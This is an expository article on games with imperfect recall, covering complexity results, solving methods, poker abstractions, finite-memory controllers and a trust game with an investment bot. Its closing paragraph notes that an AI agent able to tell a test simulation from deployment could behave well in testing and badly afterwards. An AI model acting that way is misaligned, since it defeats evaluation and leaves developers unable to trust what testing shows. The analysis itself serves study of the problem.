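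Even a unilaterally sufficient summary may have to include the whole public record, which grows with every stage. A lone player could replace her record with a belief, and this also works with opponents if the players' beliefs about the state and one another's private information don't depend on anyone's strategy. Tang and colleagues show that each player's private information and the belief based on public information then together form a mutually sufficient summary. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that this condition removes the incentive to signal, that is, to choose an action to influence what others infer from it.

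Beliefs may not be enough when players do signal. Tang and colleagues show this with another game between Alice and Bob. Chance picks −1 or +1 with equal probability and shows the number only to Alice. She then picks −1 or +1, and the product of the two numbers is the new state. Bob sees her move but not the state, and plays U or D. Alice receives a bonus c, between 0 and 1/3, for picking +1. The game is zero-sum, and Alice's payoffs are as follows:

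| Chance's number | Alice's move | New state | Bob plays U | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | c | 1 + c |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 + c | c |

This game has only one equilibrium. Whatever number she sees, Alice makes the new state +1 with probability 1/3. Bob therefore assigns probability 1/3 to the state being +1 after either move. Apart from the bonus, which he can no longer affect, his expected loss is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from U and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from D, so he is willing to randomise.

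But he has to randomise differently after the two moves. He plays U with probability 1/3 + c after −1, and 1/3 − c after +1. If c is 0.1, these probabilities are about 43% and 23%. They make Alice indifferent between her moves, because either move gives her 2/3 + 2c when chance picks −1 and 2/3 − c when it picks +1.

A belief-based strategy would require Bob to play U with the same probability after both moves, because his belief is the same. If he always played U with probability 1/3, Alice would pick +1 every time to collect the bonus. The state would then be equally likely to be −1 or +1, and Bob would prefer D. In the only equilibrium, Bob responds differently to the two moves, so the game has no belief-based equilibrium.

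Bob's belief is enough to evaluate his own actions, but it leaves out how his response affects Alice's incentives. The lone player doesn't have this problem, because nobody chooses their actions in anticipation of hers. In this game, Bob only needs to remember Alice's move as well. In longer games, remembering moves again means keeping the whole public record.

Researchers had conjectured that belief-based equilibria always exist in a class of games with private states, but Tang and colleagues report that a 2023 counterexample disproved this. They leave open whether any summary that depends on the players' strategies can guarantee an equilibrium or preserve all equilibria.

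Later work has made progress on linear-quadratic-Gaussian games, in which two opponents control the same system but receive different noisy measurements of it. A lone controller of such a system needs only her best estimate of its state. With an opponent, she also has to estimate his estimate, which depends on hers. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) suggests that an exact equilibrium generally requires an infinite-dimensional summary, although adding more belief states eventually stops helping.

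Beliefs and the best strategies are hard to compute because each depends on the other. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* describes an algorithm that computes both together for games with a fixed number of stages. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026) instead describes a method in which players take turns computing best replies. If n numbers describe the system's state, each round adds another n numbers to a player's summary. This method assumes that both players know how the system works. If a player were unsure about one of the system's parameters, she would need a separate hierarchy of beliefs for each value she considered possible.

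## Is a state-based solution easier to compute?

A state-based strategy takes little space to write down, but the best one can be much harder to find than the best history-based strategy. Suppose a player has a list of people and knows who has met whom. She names a person, forgets doing so, and then names a person again. She earns 1 if the two are different people who have met, and 0 otherwise. If she could remember her first answer, she would only need to find one pair who have met. Because she forgets, she has to use the same lottery for both answers. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus (1965), she does best to choose with equal probability among the members of the largest group in which everyone has met everyone else. If this group has k members, she earns 1 − 1/k. Computing her best payoff therefore requires computing the size of that group, and every known method can take time exponential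 in the length of the list.

### Linear constraints under perfect recall

With perfect recall, the search is easy because we can describe strategies in a way that makes the payoff linear. In three-card poker, let b, f and c be the probabilities that Player 1, holding a given card, bets, checks planning to fold to a bet, or checks planning to call one. Each must be at least 0, and b + f + c = 1. Against a fixed opponent, her expected payoff is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so finding her best strategy is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Carminati and colleagues credit this description, called the "sequence form", to Romanovskii and to von Stengel, who rediscovered it. In 1992, Koller and Megiddo used linear constraints to solve two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size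 of the game tree.

Now suppose Player 1 forgets her card before her second decision. She must then call with the same probability whichever card she checked. For the Jack and the King, this requires

c(J) × f(K) = c(K) × f(J).

This equation contains products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. The average of two allowed strategies also may not be allowed. For example, one allowed strategy is to bet with the Jack and to check and call with the King, and another is to check and fold with the Jack and to bet with the King. Their average has f(J) = c(K) = ½ and c(J) = f(K) = 0, which violates the equation. A method that moves in straight lines between strategies therefore no longer works, even though the forgetful player has fewer strategies.

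### Any polynomial can be a payoff

As mentioned earlier, a lone player's payoff is a polynomial in her action probabilities, and any polynomial can arise in this way. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove this by turning each term of the polynomial into a branch of a game tree. Their example is

3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1,

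where x and y are the probabilities of going left at two information states. Chance picks one of the four terms with probability ¼ each. If it picks the first, the player visits the x state twice and gets 12 for going left both times. For the second term she visits each state once and gets 20 for two lefts, and for the third she visits the y state twice and gets −32. The last term ends the game at once with −4. Going right at any point ends the game with 0. Each payoff is four times the coefficient, which cancels the probability of ¼.

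The tree needs only one decision for each factor in each term, so a computer can build it quickly. A fast method for finding the best state-based strategy would therefore also maximise any polynomial over probabilities quickly.

### How hard is each solution?

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by difficulty. The results on forgetful players use these:

- **P**: problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.
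- **NP**: yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**: questions of whether some choice works against every possible reply, where each choice and reply is a short list of symbols.
- **∃ℝ**: questions of whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities.
- **∃∀ℝ**: questions of whether some real numbers satisfy such conditions whatever values certain other numbers take.
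- **PLS**: searches for a solution that no small step can improve.
- **PPAD**: searches for a solution that a fixed-point argument guarantees.
- **CLS**: searches that belong to both PLS and PPAD.

A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved this.

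Forgetting can make a problem NP-hard even without absentmindedness. Take a logic puzzle with conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Chance picks one condition, and the player assigns values to its three variables one at a time. At each step she sees only the variable's name and remembers nothing from earlier steps. She earns 1 if her values satisfy the condition. A deterministic state-based strategy gives every variable a fixed value, so she can earn 1 for certain exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete. With perfect recall, she could give the same variable different values in different conditions. By the last step she would know all three names and could choose the value that satisfies more of the conditions chance might have picked.

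Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. Tossing a fair coin at each question satisfies any condition with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of answers fails. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is still NP-hard, for any fixed error below 1/8, to tell whether a player can reach a target payoff or must fall short of it by more than the error.

The table below lists the main results, including those of Koller and Megiddo and of Gimbert and colleagues. "Approximate" means that a small error is allowed, which whoever poses the problem may make exponentially small.

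| Problem | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| One player with perfect recall: find the best plan | P | P |
| One player who forgets but is not absentminded: can she reach a target payoff? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One player, absentmindedness allowed: can she reach a target payoff? | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete |
| One player: find an EDT equilibrium | No known result | PLS-complete, if the number of actions per state is bounded |
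| One player: find a CDT equilibrium | No known result | CLS-complete |
| Several players: does a Nash equilibrium exist? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Several players: does an EDT equilibrium exist? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Several players: find a CDT equilibrium | No known result | PPAD-complete |

Exact answers are harder to compute with absentmindedness because the best probabilities may be irrational. Suppose the driver earns 1 for leaving at the second or third exit and 0 otherwise. If he continues at each exit with probability p, his payoff is p(1 − p) + p²(1 − p) = p − p³, which is largest at p = 1/√3. No ratio of whole numbers or finite decimal equals this probability, so he can't prove that he can reach a target payoff simply by writing the plan down. Without absentmindedness, a lone player always has a deterministic best plan, which is easy to write down and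 check.

In games with an opponent, irrational values can appear even without absentmindedness. In the penalty shoot-out, if a goal on the left is worth 1 and a goal on the right is worth 2, the shooter should go left with probability √2/(1 + √2), about 0.59, at each decision. Gimbert and colleagues prove that solving two-player games of this kind is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is smaller than a given number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

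To show that it is hard to decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists, Tewolde and colleagues put the shoot-out inside a larger game. They shift the shoot-out's payoffs so that the most the shooter can guarantee is 0. The keeper may leave before the match, which gives both players 0. If he stays, chance picks either the shoot-out or a second game that only the shooter plays. No equilibrium has him staying, because play might then reach the shoot-out, which has no equilibrium. He is willing to leave only if the shooter's plans for the two games together would earn her at least 0 if he stayed. So the larger game has an equilibrium exactly when she can earn at least 0 in the second game, and deciding whether she can do so can be as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ.

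CDT equilibria are easier to find than EDT equilibria because each deviation changes a single visit, so a computer can check them one action at a time. Checking an EDT equilibrium requires maximising a polynomial over all the lotteries at a state. For a lone player, finding an approximate CDT equilibrium takes polynomial time if the allowed error shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the game's size. With several players, finding one is in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game in which everyone moves once. But a CDT equilibrium can be a very poor plan, as we saw earlier.

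### Methods for forgetful players

These results describe the worst cases, and many particular games are easier. One approach is to prove that no strategy can earn more than a certain amount. For the driver,

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no plan can earn more than 4/3. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, search for proofs of this kind automatically. They start with squares of low-degree polynomials and raise the degree at each step to tighten the upper bound on the best payoff. For a single player without absentmindedness, the bound is exact after a number of steps that depends on how many information states she has, but each step takes more computation than the last. One step is enough if a sum of squares also proves that the payoff is concave, as it does for the driver. A version for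 several players finds an equilibrium or proves that none exists, and needs only finitely many steps for almost all games.

Leon and colleagues prove that checking whether the payoffs are concave is NP-hard for games with polynomial payoffs of degree three or more.

A second approach is to look for a CDT equilibrium instead of the best plan. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested several algorithms on 61 one-player problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny problems. The fastest algorithms for finding CDT equilibria used regret matching, a method that programs for large poker games also use. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the current lottery, measured by changing the action at one visit at a time. In the next lottery, each action with a positive total has a probability proportional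 to that total, and actions with negative totals have probability zero.

If the driver continues with probability p, the one-visit values are 4 − 2p for continuing and 4p for exiting. If he starts with p = 1/2, these values are 3 and 2, and their average under his strategy is 2.5. Subtracting this average gives regret totals of +0.5 for continuing and −0.5 for exiting, so he next continues with probability 1. Repeating the calculation gives probabilities of 0.25, then 0.73, then 0.66, which is close to the best plan of 2/3. In the tests, regret matching was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and the plans it found earned at least as much.

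### Rearranging the game

Another way to solve a game is to turn it into an easier one with the same payoff polynomial. A lone player with A-loss recall, who forgets only what follows from forgetting her own actions, can do as well as if she remembered everything, so she can find her best plan in polynomial time. Against an opponent, A-loss recall no longer makes the problem easy. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, show that some other games become A-loss recall games if we change the order of the player's decisions. This doesn't change the payoff polynomial, because the product of the probabilities is the same in any order.

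The same idea solves the forgetful poker game against a fixed opponent. The forgetful player's second decision can't depend on her card, so we can let her choose between calling and folding before the deal. She then looks at her card and decides whether to bet. This is why comparing "always call" with "always fold" was enough to solve the game earlier.

Gimbert and colleagues also prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent A-loss recall game. We can therefore use a slow method on the original game or a fast method on the equivalent one, which may be exponentially larger.

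Carminati and colleagues find a similar trade-off for teams whose members can't communicate during play. They replace each team with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all its members know. Before a member acts, the coordinator gives her an instruction for every card she might hold. After she acts, the coordinator rules out the cards for which it had prescribed a different action. The coordinator never forgets, so the new game has perfect recall and standard methods can solve it. The members can follow the coordinator's strategy without talking during play, because they can agree on it beforehand and each work out the instructions themselves.

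The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, but a more compact form has a size of at most about

H × (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹,

where H is the number of histories, b is the largest number of actions at any state, and k measures how much one teammate knows that another doesn't. Suppose two teammates each hold one of three possible cards and have two actions. Then k is at most 6, and the factor multiplying H is at most 3⁷ = 2,187. In Texas hold'em between two teams of two, k can be as large as 2,652. Even with two actions, the factor is then a number with 1,266 digits, so this bound is no help. In experiments, Carminati and colleagues found that their method was much faster than earlier ones when k was small.

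If both sides may forget, computing the best result a side can guarantee with mixed strategies, which teammates coordinate before play, is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP. For behaviour strategies, which are a smaller set in these games, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder.

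### When the restriction makes a problem solvable

In endless games on finite graphs, restricting a player to strategies that depend only on her current observation can make a solution easier to compute. She then has finitely many deterministic strategies to choose from, instead of the infinitely many she would have if she used her whole record.

Researchers often study these games with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for stating what a group of players can force to happen. For example, one can state that players 1 and 2 have strategies that keep a system out of a dangerous state forever, whatever player 3 does. The strategies are deterministic and must succeed in every possible play. Model checking means deciding whether such a statement is true of a given system. An extension called ATL\* allows more complicated goals, such as visiting each of two states infinitely often.

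If players have imperfect information and may use their whole records, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a team has a winning strategy. Researchers had long cited this result from unpublished work by Yannakakis before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their game has three players, two of whom work together, and imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At any stage, each history the game might have followed stands for one cell of the tape. The first teammate can't distinguish the histories for some pairs of neighbouring cells, and the second can't distinguish those for other pairs, so they must carry an action required at one cell over to the next. This reproduces the movement of the machine's reading head along the tape.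 The two teammates can stay safe forever exactly when the machine never stops, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it stops.

A computer can try every state-based strategy. If each of two teammates has ten observations and two actions, they have 2²⁰ joint strategies, or about a million. Fixing one of these leaves only the other players' moves open, so the computer can search the resulting graph for a play in which the team fails. This procedure always ends, but it can take a long time because the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of observations.

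*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) compares how hard model checking is when strategies have different amounts of memory. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of storage, and 2EXPTIME those it can solve in doubly exponential time.

| Strategies allowed | ATL, full information | ATL, imperfect information | ATL\*, full information | ATL\*, imperfect information |
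|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | P | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| At most k memory states | P | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any finite memory | P | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME | Undecidable |
| Whole record | P | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME | Undecidable |

With full information, memory makes no difference to what players can achieve in ATL, so the problem is the same in all four rows.

In practice, programs try to avoid checking every strategy. In *Comparing Approaches for Model Checking Strategies under Imperfect Information and Fairness Constraints*, Busard, Pecheur and colleagues tested three search methods and found that none was best in every case. All three can save time by first discarding any move that could not be part of a winning strategy even if the players saw everything. This step is quick and never removes a move the players need.

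### Allowing a little memory

A computer that checks only state-based strategies may miss a way to win. In one of Vester's examples, a single player can wait or go at each stage, and wins only by waiting twice and then going. She recognises the starting position, but every later position looks the same to her. A deterministic state-based strategy therefore has her do the same thing at the second and third stages, so she loses. She can win with one bit of memory, which she uses to record that she has already waited at the second stage.

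Vester therefore considers strategies with at most k memory states, where k = 1 gives the state-based strategies. In the earlier example with three observations and two actions, a second memory state raises the number of deterministic strategies from 8 to 4⁶ = 4,096, because the player picks an action and a next memory state for each of the six combinations of observation and memory state. A computer can still check them all, and for a fixed number of players the problem stays in the same complexity class if we count k as part of its size. Each extra memory state lets players win some games they could not win before. In the example, if the player has to wait k times before going, she needs k memory states.

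We could try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This search will eventually find a winning strategy with finite memory if there is one, but otherwise it may never end. Vester proves that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general once there are three players. In the game used for the proof, player 3 decides when to signal each of two teammates, either at the same time or one stage apart. A teammate who receives a signal after stage v has to recite what a certain Turing machine looks like at step v of its run. The team incurs a penalty if the first recital is wrong, if simultaneous recitals differ, or if recitals one stage apart don't follow from each other. To avoid these penalties, the teammates have to recite the machine's actual run.

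The players can always do this if they remember how many stages have passed. But a player with k memory states can give at most k different recitals, so the team can win with finite memory only if the machine eventually repeats itself. No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it does.

Model checking can also be decidable when players use their whole records, if we restrict how information is spread among them. The Turing machine games depend on teammates knowing different things. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which anything an outsider tells one member of a team reaches the whole team, though teammates may still start with different information. Model checking with perfect recall is decidable in these systems for statements about this team or any part of it. The algorithm can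 find strategies that use memory, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance what the players should remember and build it into the states.

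## Why would anyone choose the restriction?

In most of the games so far, the player had no choice about forgetting. But someone who designs a player, such as a computer program, can choose to make it forget. The oldest practical reason to do so is that computers run out of memory.

### Forgetting old cards to see the present hand better

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three steps. The players bet in four rounds, one before the first step and one after each step. The no-limit version has too many information states to solve directly, so programmers solve an abstraction, a smaller game in which similar hands share an information state and the program plays them alike.

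Suppose a program has room for 10,000 categories of hand in the last of four rounds. With perfect recall, each category has to record how the program classified its hand in every round. Ten classes per round give 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences, so the program can sort its current hand into only ten classes. If it forgets the earlier classes, it can use all 10,000 for the current hand. Gimbert and colleagues point out that if an abstraction with perfect recall separates two hands in an early round, it must keep them apart in every later round, even when the difference no longer matters.

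*A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* (Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that forgets in this way. The program won the limit equilibrium event and the no-limit event at the 2008 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. It also used new types of information, so these wins alone don't show that forgetting helped. But in the paper's own experiments, programs with imperfect recall were stronger than their counterparts with perfect recall. According to Tewolde and colleagues, abstractions of this kind later became a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em.

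More recent work suggests that these programs discarded too much information. *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (2024) reports that three leading programs, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, grouped hands by how they might develop and ignored how they had developed so far. That history can matter when, for example, three of the shared cards are hearts. An opponent who bet heavily before the last card may already have had a flush in hearts if all three hearts came in the first step, but not if the third heart came last. A program that stores the bets but not the order of the cards can't tell these cases apart.

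Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KrwEmd*, restore some of the history. They describe each hand by its chances of winning, taking account of earlier rounds as well as the cards to come. They group hands whose descriptions are close in "earth mover's distance", which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one description into the other. Programs that used these groups played significantly better than programs that used existing methods, so the evidence now favours forgetting only part of the history rather than all of it.

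Choosing which information states to split is difficult. Berker and colleagues consider a designer who can split a forgetful player's information states only k times and wants to raise the player's best payoff as much as possible. This problem is NP-hard even with one player, and would remain so if the designer could instantly look up the best payoff of any one-player game. They also cite an earlier finding that a finer abstraction of a zero-sum game can have worse equilibria than a coarser one.

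*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) replaces the table of hand categories with neural networks that approximate a solution of the full game. The method was competitive with expert-designed poker abstractions and needs less knowledge of the game. This weakens the argument from economy, since a programmer who is short of memory no longer has to decide by hand what information the program should discard.

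### What the solving algorithms lose

Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program plays against itself many times and applies regret matching at every information state. Its total regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over all these games. With perfect recall, this total is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information states. Each of these grows more slowly than the number of games, so the average regret per game shrinks to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium.

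Without perfect recall, small regret at each state no longer guarantees small total regret. In the earlier game with two picks, a player who always goes left has no regret at either decision, although always going right would earn twice as much. Waugh and colleagues add that some other algorithms are not well defined when players forget. As we saw, the smaller game may also have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies for an algorithm to find.

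Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, recovered part of the guarantee by proving the first regret bound for CFR in a general class of games with imperfect recall. The bound also limits regret in the full game that the abstraction represents. In tests on die-roll poker, phantom tic-tac-toe and the dice game Bluff, forgetting saved a lot of memory and increased regret only slightly.

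The guarantee covers only the "well-formed" games mentioned earlier and a slightly looser version of them, and Čermák and colleagues call the conditions rather strict. A program that forgets more freely may still play well, as the competition results show, but its designers can only find out by testing it.

### Acting on the latest observation

Forgetting can also make a controller simpler. A robot with imperfect sensors only partially observes the process it controls, so its best strategy may depend on its whole record or on a belief computed from that record. Both can take a lot of memory or computation. A rule that uses only the latest observation is easy to store and check. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) argue in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that deterministic rules of this kind suit applications where predictability and safety are essential.

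These rules can depend on the stage as well as the observation. Each one gives an action for every observation at every stage, up to a known last stage. The algorithm starts from any such rule and improves one stage at a time. It can't safely improve all stages at once, because a new action at one stage changes which hidden states are likely later, and so changes what a later observation indicates about the hidden state.

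The order of the improvements affects the running time. After changing a stage, the algorithm must update the probabilities of the hidden states before it moves to a later stage, or the values of the actions before it moves to an earlier one. Alternating forward and backward sweeps takes one update per improvement, while always sweeping in the same direction takes almost two in a long problem, because the algorithm has to return to its starting stage after each sweep.

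Van Zuijlen and Antunes tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems. In one with 20 hidden states, four observations, two actions and six stages, there are 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, and the algorithm found the best one after 11 improvements. In another with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 stages, the algorithm took 0.7 seconds, while a method that adjusts the action probabilities gradually took 516 seconds to reach the same payoff.

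The algorithm stops when no change at a single stage helps, so it may settle on a poor rule, like the player who goes left twice. The tests compare it only with other methods of finding memoryless rules. They measure how quickly it finds such a rule but not how much the rule loses by ignoring the record. To estimate that loss, van Zuijlen and Antunes cite 2023 work by Cohen and Parmentier, whose memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of a large set of test problems.

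Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, calculate the exact loss in one problem. An object moves at random around a ring of K places, and a player earns 1 at each stage if she names its current place. She sees where it starts. After that, her sensor reports the place with probability q and otherwise reports only the latest move. If she has B bits of memory and 2ᴮ divides K, the least she can lose compared with full recall is

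γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose there are 16 places, q is ½ and γ is 0.9. With full recall she always knows the place and earns 10 in total. With no memory she earns about 5.8. One bit raises this to 6.1, two bits to 6.6, three to 7.8 and four to 10, because four bits are enough to store the place. The formula already allows her a clock, which is no help here because the object is equally likely to be anywhere at every stage.

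### What a short window misses

A common compromise is to remember only the last few observations and actions. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, study rules of this kind that have no clock. If payoffs at each stage lie between −1 and 1, they show that restricting a player to a window of m stages adds at most

4(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹/(1 − γ)²

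to her loss. Here ρ = Sαβ, where S is the number of hidden states. Every state must lead to every state with probability at least α, whatever the player does, and every observation must have probability at least β in every state. Under these conditions old information fades. If two players start with different beliefs and then take the same action and see the same observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ρ.

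The guarantee can be very weak. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's test problem, a hidden state has two values and switches with probability 0.05 per stage. A player can use a stage to probe the state, which gives a fairly reliable reading, or act on her best guess. The smallest observation probability is 0.025, so ρ = 2 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.0025. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound drops below the largest loss possible in any such problem only when the window exceeds about 1,200 stages.

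The experiment used windows of one to five stages, and the best achievable value in the approximate model rose with each extra stage. With a small window, the best rule is to probe, act on the result for m stages, and probe again when the result drops out of the window. A player with a shorter window therefore spends more of her time probing. But for a fixed accuracy, each extra stage also multiplies the amount of data that the theorem requires for learning by at least (3/0.025)² = 14,400, where 3 is the number of actions.

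When old information loses relevance too slowly, a window can miss the best strategy. Kutay and colleagues prove this with a problem in which a player must guess a hidden bit. In the smallest version, the bit stays in place for at most seven stages before chance draws a new one. At every stage, the player sees how long the current bit has been in place and a noisy signal of its value.

Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.4 and each signal is correct with probability 0.8. If she has seen c ones in a stages, the odds that the bit is 1 are

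(0.4/0.6) × 4²ᶜ⁻ᵃ.

The order of the signals doesn't matter, so she can guess as well as anyone by keeping a count. The count runs from 0 to 7, which takes three bits of memory.

Suppose she instead uses those three bits to store the last three signals. If the signals over seven stages are 0000001 or 1110001, she remembers 000 and currently sees 1, so she has to treat the two sequences alike. But the single one in the first sequence makes it almost certain that the bit is 0, while the four ones in the second give a probability of 8/11 that the bit is 1. Both sequences can occur, so she sometimes makes the worse guess. A clock doesn't help, because both sequences end at the same stage, and neither does randomising. Kutay and colleagues prove that storing recent signals causes a strictly positive loss for every memory of three or more bits, while a count needs no more space and loses nothing.

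They also compared a window with other uses of the same memory on 11 standard test problems. Their own method, RECAP, stores a rough belief from a short list of typical beliefs that it chooses in advance. After each observation and action, it updates the stored belief and rounds the result to the nearest one on the list. RECAP uses the same rule at every stage, so it doesn't keep track of the stage number. Average payoffs on five of the problems were as follows.

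| Problem | Bits of memory | Recent observations | RECAP | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line4_2goals | 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| marking | 2 | 2.56 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| shuttle | 3 | 0.00 | 32.94 | 32.94 |
| network | 3 | −108.57 | 272.62 | 290.10 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 2.08 |

The window did almost as well as the full belief on the first problem but earned nothing on "shuttle". RECAP equalled the full belief on five of the 11 problems, but in "4x5x2" even four well-chosen bits earned less than a third as much as the full belief. A designer who wants a simple controller therefore has to know the problem well enough to tell which distinctions affect the choice of action.

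### A bot that earns trust by forgetting

In these control problems, more memory would never hurt a player who used it well, but it can hurt when there is a second player. Berker and colleagues give an example in which Alice has a small amount of money, ε, and can either trust an investment bot called Bobble with it or walk away. If she trusts Bobble, they begin with a free trial. If Bobble defects in the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a little compensation. If it cooperates, it gains access to her money and can either invest it for both of them or steal it.

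| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | ε |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then defects | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over. It then has a single information state and cooperates with some probability p each time. Trusting it is worth p² + 2ε(1 − p) to Alice, which exceeds the ε she gets by walking away by

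(p − ε)² + ε(1 − ε).

This is positive for every p if ε is between 0 and 1, so Alice always trusts Bobble. Bobble's expected payoff is then 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p², which increases up to p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. The payoffs are 2 for Bobble and 1 for Alice.

With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then run off with the money. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble gets 0 and she keeps only ε. If ε is 0.1, the added recall lowers Bobble's payoff by 2 and Alice's by 0.9. A clock would have the same effect, because Bobble could use it to work out when the trial was over. Berker and colleagues compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

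A forgetful Bobble faces the same decision as the absentminded driver, with payoffs of 0 at the first exit, 3 at home and 2 at the motel. As we saw, the driver should always continue unless home is worth more than twice as much as the motel. So forgetting keeps Bobble fully honest only if running off with the money is worth at most 4. If it were worth 6, Bobble would do best to cooperate with probability ¾ each time, and would sometimes steal the money.

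The loss from recall comes entirely from Alice's response. If she had to trust Bobble whatever it remembered, recall would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. Recall can't make a lone player's best plan worse, because nobody else responds to it and she can ignore whatever she remembers.

Bobble could also win Alice's trust by committing to a strategy in advance. Suppose it has perfect recall and can publicly bind itself to cooperate in the trial, and afterwards to cooperate with a probability just above ε. Alice would then expect slightly more than ε from trusting it, so she would accept, and Bobble would earn almost 3 − ε. With ε at 0.1, Bobble would get about 2.9 from commitment, compared with 2 from forgetting, but Alice would get barely more than 0.1 instead of 1.

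Berker and colleagues also note that the power to commit to a lottery never harms the player who has it, whereas recall can. Commitment can do harm if the player has to name a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent would choose the move that beats it.

Forgetting helps Bobble only if Alice believes that it forgets. If she thinks Bobble secretly remembers with probability r, trusting it is worth 1 − r to her and not trusting it is worth ε, so she trusts it as long as r is below 1 − ε. Because ε is small, she trusts it even when she thinks it probably remembers.

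### Privacy, teams and tests

A designer may also have to make a program forget for legal or ethical reasons. Tewolde and colleagues repeat an example from Vincent Conitzer, in which a driving assistant takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. To do this well, it has to judge the driver's skill, but it isn't allowed to store information about them.

In other cases nobody chooses the forgetting, and the model describes how information is spread out. Teammates who can't talk during play act like one forgetful player. So does a program that runs on several machines, if one machine has to act before it learns what happened at another.

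Developers may also test an AI agent in a simulation before they let it act in the real world. If the agent can't tell the two apart and doesn't remember the test, it is in Bobble's position, since bad behaviour might end the test before it can gain anything. But if it notices any reliable difference between them, its single information state splits in two, and it can then behave well in the test and badly afterwards.
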